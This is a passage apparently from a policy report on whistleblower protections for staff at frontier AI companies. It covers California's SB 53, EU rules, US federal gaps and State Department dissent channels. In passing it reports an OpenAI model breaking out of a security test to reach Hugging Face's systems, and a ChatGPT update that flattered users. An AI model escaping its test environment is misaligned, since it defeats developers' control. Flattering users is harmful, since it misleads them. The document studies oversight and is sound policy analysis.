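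SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

Its whistleblower section protects only a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include deaths or injuries after a company loses control of a model. A researcher who tests whether models help with biological weapons should qualify. An engineer who works on billing probably doesn't, even if she comes across the same evidence. The definition does not mention contractors or former staff. The outside contractors used Anthropic's models while the biological weapons filters were off, so they were well placed to notice the problem, but they did not work for Anthropic.

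A covered employee may report a violation of SB 53, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that arises from a catastrophic risk. She needs reasonable cause to believe what she reports. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of the following:

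- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

This definition leaves out many serious harms. If criminals use a model to attack a hospital's computers and direct each step themselves, the attack doesn't count because it has human oversight. Damage that builds up slowly across millions of users doesn't count either, because it is not a single incident.

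SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk would rarely cover concerns about child safety, such as those a senior safety executive raised at OpenAI. The company fired her in January 2026, within weeks of her raising them and objecting to a product launch, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her concerns had nothing to do with it.

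Sayidali and colleagues also describe an OpenAI model that broke out of a security test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an employee had foreseen this, her concern would have been on California's list, which includes models evading control. But she would also have needed reason to expect dozens of casualties or a billion dollars of damage.

The size threshold, though, applies only to dangers, so a covered employee can report any violation of SB 53, however little harm it is likely to do. The larger companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. A company that breaks its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so some noncompliance reports now allege a breach of the law. But a promise that appears only in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and not in its SB 53 framework, may still be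 voluntary.

Employees outside the definition are still protected by an older state law if they report suspected violations of state or federal law, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations. SB 53 preserves their right to report violations of the new act. The billing engineer could therefore report that her company had broken its framework, but the older law would not protect her for reporting a danger that involved no violation.

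SB 53 protects reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. It does not list journalists, outside experts, or the state's Office of Emergency Services, although it requires that office to accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public. An employee who wrote only to that office might have to rely on the older law for protection.

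Covered employees can also use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. Officials must keep the caller's identity confidential during their initial review, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*.

### What the company must provide

Companies covered by SB 53 must tell covered employees about their rights, through a notice at work or in writing every year. They may not make or enforce contracts that stop these employees from making protected reports. The larger companies must also provide a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports about the same dangers and violations. Employees can use this process if they believe in good faith that such a danger or violation exists, which is a lower standard than the one for protection from retaliation.

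The company must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in a report.

SB 53's monthly update requirement is firmer than what OpenAI's policy promises for safety concerns or Anthropic's for noncompliance reports. But a company could apparently meet it by telling the employee each month that it is still looking into the concern. SB 53 does not set a deadline for a decision, require an investigator who had no part in the launch, or give the employee an appeal. The State Department at least promises its dissenters a substantive reply.

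Directors will see the report itself and the company's response, which makes it harder for a compliance office to keep a safety concern from them. But they may see the report up to three months late, and the law does not require them to act on it.

### Proving retaliation

An employee who sues under SB 53 must first show that her report probably contributed to the company's decision to punish her. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. According to FindLaw's text of the section, in force from January 2026, the court can make the company pay a successful employee's legal fees and can order it to stop the retaliation while the case continues. Before deciding on that order, the judge must consider whether other staff might be afraid to speak.

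The burden of proof matters in disputes like the one over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling information. If a covered employee showed that a protected report had contributed to her dismissal, the company would need strong evidence that it would have fired anyone else for the same conduct. She could also use the lawsuit to request records of how the company had treated her colleagues. SB 53 would not protect her for sending company documents to outside researchers, who are not on its list of recipients.

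### Cases A and B in California

In Case B, if the company's SB 53 framework required the missing test, the researcher can report a violation to her manager or to the Attorney General, who can sue for the penalty. She doesn't have to show that the model is dangerous. If only a voluntary scaling policy required the test, she needs another basis for her report. The larger companies must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, so she could check whether the company's summary describes a test that never took place. A materially false statement about catastrophic risk is also a violation, unless the company made it reasonably and in good faith.

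In Case A, the harm the researcher fears from a biological weapon would certainly count as catastrophic. But she has no proof that the model can cause it, since her complaint is that nobody tried hard enough to find out. A court might accept that she had reasonable cause to believe the launch was dangerous, because the model was tested for four days with easy questions and without the search tools customers will have, or it might decide she had shown only that the danger was uncertain.

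If her belief was reasonable, she was protected from the moment she first told her manager, whether or not she thought of herself as a whistleblower. Enforcement is weaker, because SB 53 penalizes late or missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the framework, but not a weak test that satisfied the framework. The Attorney General could pass her report to the legislature, the governor or another agency, but SB 53 does not let him order a better test.

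| Who reports | Case A: the test was too weak | Case B: the company skipped the test |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher who assesses catastrophic risks | Protected if she reasonably believes the danger is catastrophic | Protected if she reasonably believes the company broke its SB 53 framework |
| Employee in an unrelated job | Protected only if she reasonably believes a law was broken | Protected by the older state law on the same condition |
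| Independent contractor | Apparently not protected by either law | Apparently not protected by either law |

From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised information each year about covered employees' reports. That should give outsiders their first official evidence of how often staff use the law.

### The European rules

The EU's Whistleblower Directive requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the directive to breaches of that act (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya, *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*). According to Pingen (2026), *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, this protection applies from 2 August 2026. Some reports about AI already had protection because they concerned product safety or privacy.

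The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) covers far more people than SB 53, including employees in any job, contractors, shareholders, directors, trainees, job applicants and people who have left. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer for someone else's report.

But the reporter must have reasonable grounds to believe she is revealing a breach, which can include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule. A danger that is entirely lawful doesn't count. Case A might still qualify in Europe, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with methods that reflect the state of the art. The researcher could argue that her company's test didn't meet that standard.

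The directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel run by an impartial person or department. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgment. The directive defines feedback as information on the action taken or planned and the reasons for it. Employees can also go straight to a public authority.

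If she later suffers harm at work and sues, the court must presume that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must justify its actions. Her contract cannot waive these rights or send the dispute to private arbitration.

National law may be weaker than the directive. Koivula and Koch, in a guide to the EU rules, note that in 2024 the European Commission found shortcomings in several countries' versions. They also think it is unclear whether risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model would qualify. Excluding those risks would leave a serious gap, since outsiders know least about models while they are used only internally.

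### Reporting to the AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, opened a reporting tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a model's developer can send documents in any EU language and answer questions through a secure inbox without giving their names, according to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Pingen reports that the office confirms receipt within seven working days and decides within 14 whether it can handle the case. Feedback should follow within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

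Staff in the United States can use the tool too, but AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) warns that they do not get the EU's protection from retaliation, which requires an employment contract governed by EU law. SB 53 doesn't list foreign regulators among its recipients, so a researcher in San Francisco who wrote only to the AI Office might have no protection under either law. She would depend on the office to keep her identity secret. AIWI, which had some input into the tool's policies, thinks the tool's confidentiality rules look strong but says it is not yet known how well they work in practice.

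### Going public in Europe

The directive protects someone who goes to the press or the public only if she meets one of these conditions:

- She has reported to a public authority, with or without telling her employer first, and nobody took appropriate action within the time limit.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage would be irreversible.
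- She has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to the authority would expose her to retaliation or achieve little, for example because it is colluding with her employer.

The first condition sets how long staff must wait before an internal process has failed, which the 2024 "right to warn" letter left open. The second might cover a researcher whose company is about to publish the weights of an unlawfully dangerous model, because the company could never take them back. Under either condition, staff may reveal trade secrets if they reasonably believe this is necessary to expose the breach. SB 53 has no equivalent right to go public. Koivula and Koch caution that member states have implemented this part of the directive differently, often making public disclosure a last resort.

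### The gap in American federal law

An American employee who reports a concern only to her employer can lack protection that she would have had by going to a regulator. Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty, told senior managers that he suspected breaches of securities law. The company fired him before he had told the SEC, and he sued under Dodd-Frank. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him because Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation protects only whistleblowers, whom the law defines as people who give information to the SEC.

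An older law, Sarbanes-Oxley, does protect internal reports of fraud at publicly traded companies. But employees have only 180 days to file a retaliation complaint with the Labor Department, and they cannot get the double back pay that Dodd-Frank offers. Both laws concern financial wrongdoing, so a warning about a dangerous model is protected only if it also reveals something like a false statement to investors.

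The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill much of this gap. Senator Chuck Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced it in May 2025, and it went to the Senate's health and labour committee, according to the U.S. Congress' record of the bill, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). It would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of casualties. PolicySoup's summary, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, says the bill covers reports made internally or to regulators, the Justice Department or Congress. An employee who suffered retaliation could get her job back, with back pay and damages.

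The bill was still a proposal at the start of December 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had offered nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October the House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's had not got past committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

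New York's RAISE Act, which also regulates frontier AI companies, has no whistleblower provisions, but the state's general whistleblower law protects private employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Sayidali and colleagues note that most state whistleblower laws cover only reports of legal violations and that New York is the exception. The researcher in Case A might therefore be better off in New York than in California, because she would not have to show that the danger was catastrophic.

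The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, and it is unclear whether they will include a reporting channel for staff. Even if they do, a voluntary commitment would not by itself let an employee sue over retaliation.

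### Where a diplomat can go

A State Department employee reporting wrongdoing has better outside routes than most AI staff. If her embassy never ran the required human rights check on a foreign army unit, for example, she can tell the department's Inspector General or go outside the department to the Office of Special Counsel. If that office finds a substantial likelihood that she is right, it can require the department head to investigate and report back, and the findings go to the president and Congress. She can also write to Congress directly, subject to the rules on classified information.

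If the embassy ran the check but she thinks it was worthless, no outside body has to consider whether she is right. The Office of Special Counsel has no authority over most policy disputes. A member of Congress may take an interest and question officials, but doesn't have to answer her. Her formal route is the Dissent Channel, which goes no higher than the Secretary.

The researcher in Case A is in a slightly better position because California lets her report a catastrophic danger to someone outside the company, even if the danger breaks no rule. But the Attorney General's office has no duty to assess the test or reply to her.

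### The companies' objections

AI executives worry that staff will give away trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. California's SB 53 addresses much of this worry by limiting who can receive a report. It exempts these reports from public records requests and requires officials to strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security before passing them on. Companies still have to trust a state office to protect details that a rival or a weapon-maker might want. That risk justifies securing the office's systems, but it is a poor reason to keep the information from regulators altogether.

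Another fear is that strong protections make companies unmanageable, because an employee who expects to be fired could file a report first. SB 53 makes it harder to dismiss a covered employee who has reported something, sometimes even when the company has good reasons. The company can still dismiss her for unrelated conduct, but it needs records to prove its case. SB 53 limits this problem by defining covered employees narrowly, but this leaves most staff without protection when they report dangers that are lawful. The EU covers nearly everyone and instead requires penalties for people who knowingly report false information.

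Companies could also object that "substantial and specific danger" is too vague and would turn every technical disagreement into a legal dispute. Sayidali and colleagues reply that federal whistleblower law has used the phrase for decades. Koch campaigns for such protections, but the point about precedent is sound. Courts have less experience applying it to a model whose abilities nobody has measured properly, so some early cases will be hard to predict.

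The industry's broadest complaint is that companies must follow different rules in each state. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that met certain federal or European commitments as complying with California's rules. SB 53 allows something like this for reporting safety incidents, but not for protecting whistleblowers. A bipartisan House draft would go further and override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so its protections for staff could disappear unless Congress exempted or replaced them. A single national standard would be simpler for companies, and it would help staff in states with weaker laws if it protected people who report dangers that are not yet illegal.

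## Do these channels change decisions?

As far as outsiders can tell, staff dissent rarely reverses a decision. At the State Department, a few messages have led to modest changes, and one famous protest came before a policy change that had several other causes. At frontier AI companies, there is no publicly documented case of a formal staff report delaying, altering or stopping a model launch.

### What counts as influence

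Dissent can influence a decision without reversing it. Leaders may keep a policy but adjust it, for instance by adding a safeguard or moving a date. They may also reject an argument and return to it a year later, when the policy is failing. A dissenter who persuades nobody still leaves a document that a legislator, board or court can use.

These outcomes differ in value to the researcher in Case A, who thinks her company's test for biological weapons risks was too weak. A reversal would stop the launch. A later change of mind might lead to a better test for the next model. If something went wrong, a record would mostly help people work out who had known what.

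It is hard to say how often dissent messages change decisions, because the State Department publishes no outcomes and the public knows mainly about messages that leaked or won their authors an award. The leaked messages tend to be about wars and presidents' signature policies, which leaders have already publicly committed to. A message about visa procedures might succeed without anyone outside the department hearing of it.

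The Dissent Channel also receives mainly arguments that have already failed to persuade a supervisor, because an objection that a supervisor accepts never reaches it. So even a well-run channel would probably have a low success rate.

### Five dissents

| Dissent | Signers | Request | Reply | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia, April 1993 | 12 or 13 | Military action against the Serb forces besieging Bosnian cities | A meeting with the Secretary of State | No change that summer; NATO air strikes and a peace deal in 1995 |
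| Syria, June 2016 | 51 | A more assertive military role | The Secretary met several of the authors | No change under President Obama |
| Travel ban, January 2017 | About 1,000 | A different approach from barring citizens of seven mostly Muslim countries | A White House spokesman told dissenters to accept the policy or leave | Revised bans until 2021 |
| Kabul, July 2021 | 23 | Faster evacuation efforts as the Taliban advanced | A written reply that reportedly agreed with them | Kabul fell a month later |
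| USAID, March 2025 | More than 700 | An end to the dismantling of the aid agency | None made public | USAID stopped running aid programmes that July |

The Bosnia letter has the best claim to have changed policy, but it did not go through the Dissent Channel. Janet Bogue (2025), the desk officer for Yugoslavia at the time, explains in an oral history that managers between her office and Secretary Warren Christopher were rewriting memos to play down the atrocities. She and her colleagues wanted to bypass them, but thought the Dissent Channel was for people overseas. A friend on Christopher's staff handed him the letter through his car window. He met the signers the following Monday and asked how the United States would get out once it was in. They left believing that he had listened but that nothing would change.

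They were right for a while. In July, Christopher ruled out military action to stop the fighting around Sarajevo, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Rules Out Military Force to Aid Bosnians*. Marshall Harris, who had started the letter, resigned on 4 August, and two other officers resigned later that month.

Bogue says the administration had done most of what the letter suggested within a year, but she calls the letter "one piece of a broader puzzle". Eric Rubin, another signer, told The Foreign Service Journal (2013) that the letter had no direct effect but helped create the climate for the later shift. Both have reason to be proud of the letter, so their modest accounts of its effect are more believable.

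There were many other factors besides the letter, including the worsening war. The administration was already reviewing its Bosnia policy when the letter arrived, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Dept. Aides Urge Use of Military Force in Bosnia*. Madeleine Albright, the ambassador to the United Nations, had separately urged air strikes. An analysis in the Congressional Record (1994) also lists pressure from the press, human rights groups, members of Congress and the Bosnian government.

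The Congressional Research Service nevertheless names a leaked "1992" Dissent Channel message on Bosnia as the one message that appeared to affect policy, saying that people have credited it with helping to prompt the 1995 peace deal. This is almost certainly the 1993 letter, misdated and wrongly described as a Dissent Channel message, so the channel's best-known success probably came from people who avoided the channel. Other officers did use it on Bosnia, but their messages are much less well known.

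The officers who signed the letter had some advantages over later dissenters. Rubin thought the letter carried weight because nearly every officer working on the crisis had signed it. Bogue's group decided against collecting signatures from anyone else. By contrast, the former diplomat Harry Kopp argues that the Syria and travel ban messages became political statements once large numbers of people had signed them and someone had leaked them. Their real audience was then the public, and a Secretary who gave way would have appeared to lose a public fight.

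### Syria and the travel ban

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) reports that Secretary of State John Kerry met several of the Syria dissenters and made sure they knew he took their concerns seriously, and that the press described him as sympathetic. The policy stayed the same because the president, not Kerry, made it. Persuading even the channel's most senior reader may therefore not be enough to change a policy.

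The United States did strike a Syrian air base in April 2017, but under a new president who was responding to a chemical attack. Someone who looked only at the memo and the strike could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the memo led to the strike.

The travel ban also provides only weak evidence that dissent changed a policy. According to The Nation, the dissenters' five-page memo argued that shutting out more than 200 million legitimate travellers to stop a few dangerous ones would not make the country safer. Within weeks the administration replaced the order with a narrower one, but federal courts had already blocked the original. The Supreme Court upheld a later version in 2018, and President Biden ended the ban on his first day in office.

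### Kabul

According to The Washington Times (2021), 23 people at the US embassy in Kabul warned on 13 July 2021 that Afghan forces might collapse and asked for faster evacuation efforts. The dissent channel seems to have delivered their message as intended. *Biden's Failure in Afghanistan* (Monaghan, 2025) quotes a released email showing that both Deputy Secretaries and the Under Secretary for Political Affairs received it the same day.

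The sender also asked whether these officials wanted to give "initial guidance to shape our response". Monaghan, who writes for a conservative legal group, takes this as proof that the department cared only about public relations, but it is more likely that somebody was preparing the reply that the rules require. The email doesn't show what guidance the officials gave or whether any of them argued for a change of plan.

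Darrell Issa, a Republican congressman who read both the cable and the department's reply, summarised the reply as "We hear you, and we agree", according to Amu TV. If that is accurate, the department's leaders recognised the danger and took it seriously. Some of what the embassy staff wanted was also already under way. Biden had said on 8 July, before the cable was sent, that flights for Afghans who had worked with American forces would begin that month. The cable cannot have caused that decision, though it may have added urgency. Kabul fell on 15 August, long before the department's normal deadline for a reply.

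The cable did become useful as a record. After the House Foreign Affairs Committee subpoenaed it, Secretary Antony Blinken let the committee's members read it along with his reply. The committee's *McCaul Secures Access to Dissent Cable for All HFAC Members* calls this the first time Congress had received a dissent cable, although POGO says the department had reportedly given Congress the text of the Syria message. The committee's chairman, Michael McCaul, said "the dissenters were right". He was a Republican investigating a Democratic administration, but the speed of the collapse supports his claim.

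### USAID

By the time the 2025 message was circulating, officials had already decided to end nearly 5,800 of the 6,200 multi-year aid awards they had reviewed, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Diplomats in Dissent Cable to Rubio Protest USAID Dismantling* (2025). The Bulwark reported that the signers asked the administration to restore foreign aid, stop the layoffs and follow federal employment rules in any future layoffs.

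Ten of the people behind the message later won an award from the diplomats' union. Andrea Capellán, one of the ten, says in the union's profile of them (AFSA, 2025) that Secretary Marco Rubio publicly denied that the cable existed, but the profile does not quote his denial. The cable was real, since Reuters had seen a copy and The Bulwark had confirmed its authenticity with a second source.

AFSA says the message prompted congressional inquiries and increased scrutiny of the decision to dismantle the agency. That may be true, but Congress had many other reasons to ask about the closure, and AFSA represents the people who were losing their jobs. Eric Burkett, another winner, was proud of the protest "no matter how fruitless it appears to have been".

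### Smaller successes

POGO found few public success stories. In early 2013 the diplomat David Holmes complained that the department had divided responsibility for Afghanistan and Pakistan between overlapping offices. According to his award citation, he made leaders reassess the arrangement, and the Obama administration reportedly planned to close the special office he had criticised. In 2017 Elzar Camper, a security specialist, proposed a larger role for his bureau in vetting visa applicants. The department's leaders mostly did not engage with his argument, but his own bureau's leaders used some of his recommendations in meetings with National Security Council staff.

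Both men asked for changes in how the government organised its work. Leaders could agree without admitting that a war or a campaign promise was a mistake, and Camper's own bureau stood to gain from his proposal. Two cases are weak evidence, but an AI company would probably also find it easier to improve a test for its next model than to withdraw a model it has just launched.

Dissenters do not always know what effect they have had. José Garzón used USAID's separate Direct Channel in 2013 to raise the agency's poor record of hiring Hispanic staff, and felt that his dissent had "bounced like a dead cat". But Donald Steinberg, the agency's former deputy head, told POGO that the agency had responded by no longer filtering out applicants without a master's degree. Joseph Cassidy learned that officials had raised his objection to the embassy's strategy in Iraq at a National Security Council meeting.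 Long afterwards, the Policy Planning Staff told him informally that his objection had merit, though not enough to stop "the train moving down the tracks".

Berndt and Holzer give the most favourable assessment. In *The Foreign Service Journal* (2023), they answer "in short, yes" to the question of whether messages have an impact, because the department may adapt a policy, shift its timing or start a review. They add that some dissents influenced how leaders thought about the same problem years later. Holzer had recently been deputy director of the Policy Planning Staff (Dorman, *Recognizing Achievement, Looking Ahead*), so she has probably read messages that critics have not, but she was also assessing a channel she had helped run. She and Berndt name no recent policy that changed, because the recent files are classified.

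Kopp thinks only a handful of the hundreds of messages affected policy. He and the two insiders may be counting different things. He is probably right if only reversals count, but the number could be much higher if it is enough for officials to discuss an objection and change a date.

The evidence is firmer for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, because its published case files sometimes show what a dissenter achieved. POGO found that it was not uncommon for the agency to change or clarify its policies as a result of a dissent.

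### What outsiders know about AI companies

The best-documented cases at OpenAI involve people who spoke up informally or went around the executives.

In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India, without first getting approval from the safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. Kokotajlo described this test to the New York Times, and Microsoft confirmed it after first denying it. According to *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Sam Altman by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, OpenAI's independent directors found out when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Neither Altman nor Greg Brockman, the company's president, had mentioned the test there.

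This is close to Case B, in which a company skips a required safety step. The employee told a director in a minute or two, but only because they happened to meet. The test had already begun, and there is no sign that the tip changed it. The tip did give the directors another reason to doubt that Altman was telling them what they needed to know. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said publicly that he had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes.

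A year later, in the autumn of 2023, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director himself, went to the board on purpose. He sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. In October 2025, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had sent the memo in a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He had not shown it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away. He also said he had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman.

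The directors dismissed Altman on 17 November. Almost all of OpenAI's staff, including Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Toner, Sutskever and a third director, Tasha McCauley, lost their board seats.

The memo had the largest known effect of any internal complaint at an AI company, but that effect lasted less than a week. The board could legally act on the memo but lacked the support of staff or investors, partly because of the secrecy. Secrecy stopped Altman from heading off the discussion, but it also meant that nobody had tested the accusations against his account, and the directors could not easily explain themselves afterwards. Sutskever acknowledged under oath that much of his evidence came from one colleague, Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

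His memo is weak evidence about safety channels, though. It concerned Altman's honesty and management, and the law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety. OpenAI also did not yet have its current hotline or published policy.

A smaller episode is closer to Case A. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company disclosed that some expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because its measurements and user trials looked good. It began withdrawing the update three days later, called the launch the wrong decision, and said that such misgivings could block a launch in future. The testers had not used a formal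 channel, and users' complaints were the main reason for the reversal. But OpenAI admitted that it had given too little weight to expert judgement it could not yet quantify, which is what the researcher in Case A offers.

The clearest change in company policy came from outside pressure. OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement terms after Kokotajlo resigned and the press published the agreements.

None of this shows that the formal channels fail. A company that delayed a launch because of a staff report might well not announce it, since that would reveal a weakness and perhaps the employee's identity. OpenAI says its board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release over safety concerns, but it has not published a case in which a staff report led it to do so. Anthropic's one narrow statement about reports does not cover their effect on launches. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published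 no outcomes. Companies could publish a yearly count of reports that led to a new test, a restriction or a delay without identifying anyone.

### Do the channels absorb dissent?

A channel that rarely changes policy could still help leaders by keeping their critics quiet. James Thomson, an East Asia specialist who had worked in the State Department and the White House, described this process in his April 1968 Atlantic essay *How Could Vietnam Happen?* and called it the "domestication" of dissenters.

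His main example was George Ball, the Under Secretary of State, who doubted the war early on. Ball's colleagues encouraged him to become their official devil's advocate and asked him from time to time to make his case. This let Ball feel that he had fought for what was right, and let the others feel that they had given the opposing view a full hearing. Then they escalated the war. Once everyone expected Ball to object, his objection was no longer a sign that anything unusual was wrong.

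Thomson also explained why people put up with this. Officials' most valuable asset is a reputation for being effective, and they can lose it by making a fuss. So they give way on today's issue to have influence on the next one, then give way on that one too. Thomson called this the "effectiveness trap". He included himself, admitting that he had enjoyed it when his White House boss called him his favourite dove.

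Thomson wrote before the Dissent Channel existed, but Gurman's history of it makes a similar case about the institution. In The Foreign Service Journal (2011), she treats the channel's failure to affect policy as a sign that it had succeeded in quelling dissent. It gave diplomats a regulated place to object and reduced the risk to presidents that diplomats would do so in public. Even Thomas Boyatt, whose 1974 warning about Cyprus Secretary Henry Kissinger ignored, described much the same effect, though more favorably, when he said that the channel "helps to defuse the inevitable tensions policy disagreements generate".

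The argument explains why an administration would set up a channel and then ignore the messages it received. But several dissenters were clearly not absorbed. The three diplomats who resigned over the Iraq war in 2003 had all sent Dissent Channel messages, according to the Congressional Research Service. Harris resigned within four months of the Bosnia letter. The Syria, travel ban, Kabul and USAID messages all reached the press, which is what the channel's founders wanted to prevent.

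In these cases, though, the channel failed to absorb the dissent, which makes them the easiest to see. Someone who sent a message, received a polite reply and went back to work would leave no public trace. Nobody knows how many such people would otherwise have resigned or gone public, so the number the channel has quietened is unknown.

Bogue's case fits either account. Soon after the Bosnia letter, Christopher hired her as a speechwriter. He needed someone who knew Bosnia, and he liked showing that he was open to dissent. She travelled with him and wrote his speeches, which gave her more access than most desk officers get. He also gained a visible dissenter on his staff while his policy stayed the same, an arrangement similar to what Thomson described.

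### Keeping expertise inside

Defenders of dissent channels reply that resigning is often worse. If everyone who objects leaves, only people who agree or don't care remain, and they make the next decision without the best-informed critics. Bogue remembers reading that the diplomat George Kennan regretted resigning because he could no longer influence policy. Thomson allowed that the war might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left sooner.

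Experts who stay can also be ready when circumstances change. When the Clinton administration finally moved towards intervention in Bosnia, it could draw on officials who had already worked out the case for it. The same would be true at an AI company after a serious incident, when executives want to know what a better test would look like.

The value of the written record depends on who can obtain it. Boyatt's Cyprus memo remained secret for more than 30 years, until the National Security Archive won its release in court. By then it was useful to historians but too late to help Cyprus. The Kabul cable reached Congress in about two years, because a committee had the power to demand it and a political reason to do so. Private companies' files are even harder to obtain, since freedom of information law doesn't cover them. The public learned how Sutskever had written and sent his memo only because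 Musk had sued.

Leaders may also have reasons that dissenters don't know about. In April 1971, staff at the US consulate in Dhaka protested against their government's silence while Pakistan's army massacred civilians. They didn't know that Kissinger was using Pakistan as a go-between in his secret approach to China. The White House knew about the killings but had decided that China mattered more, and a better-written telegram would not have changed that decision. This didn't weaken the dissenters' moral case, but they had misjudged what they needed to argue against.

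### Deciding whether to stay

Someone who accepts Thomson's argument should be suspicious of her own reasons for staying. Being invited to meetings and thanked for her candour is not evidence of influence. Before she objects, she could write down what she expects to change and by when, because a deadline she keeps only in her head is much easier to postpone. The researcher in Case A might decide to stay if the company gives its next model the search tools that customers will have, and to leave if it repeats the four-day test.

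Someone who cares more about keeping expertise inside the organization would accept a slower result. She might lose the argument over this launch but stay because she will help design the next test, or because her replacement would not have noticed the problem. Staying for these reasons makes sense only if she really will be involved. The ethicist J. Patrick Dobel argues that conflicted officials should stay while they can still fight for a correction, and leave once they are ignored and have no power to act or speak. The diplomat Steve Walker applies Dobel's work to the Bosnia resignations.

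Stephen Walker, the Croatia desk officer in 1993 and no relation to the author, reached that point in August. Twelve colleagues had already dissented without result. He says that managers suspected his group of leaking and had excluded it from policymaking. Then he heard that the United States would press the Bosnian Muslims to accept partition, and that he would have to help. He had been willing to defend a policy he disliked as long as he could try to change it, but he no longer could. He resigned three days later.

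Neither argument removes the drawbacks of leaving. A researcher who resigns loses access to the data behind her objection, may still be bound by confidentiality, and cannot check whether the company later fixes the test. She may also have a family to support or unvested equity. Bogue, who stayed, told new diplomats that anyone unwilling to walk away from the State Department was not prepared to dissent. Boyatt also stayed and twice became an ambassador. He told POGO he stood by his decision not to give his Cyprus memo to Congress or the press, but he also wrote that the decision had haunted him ever since.
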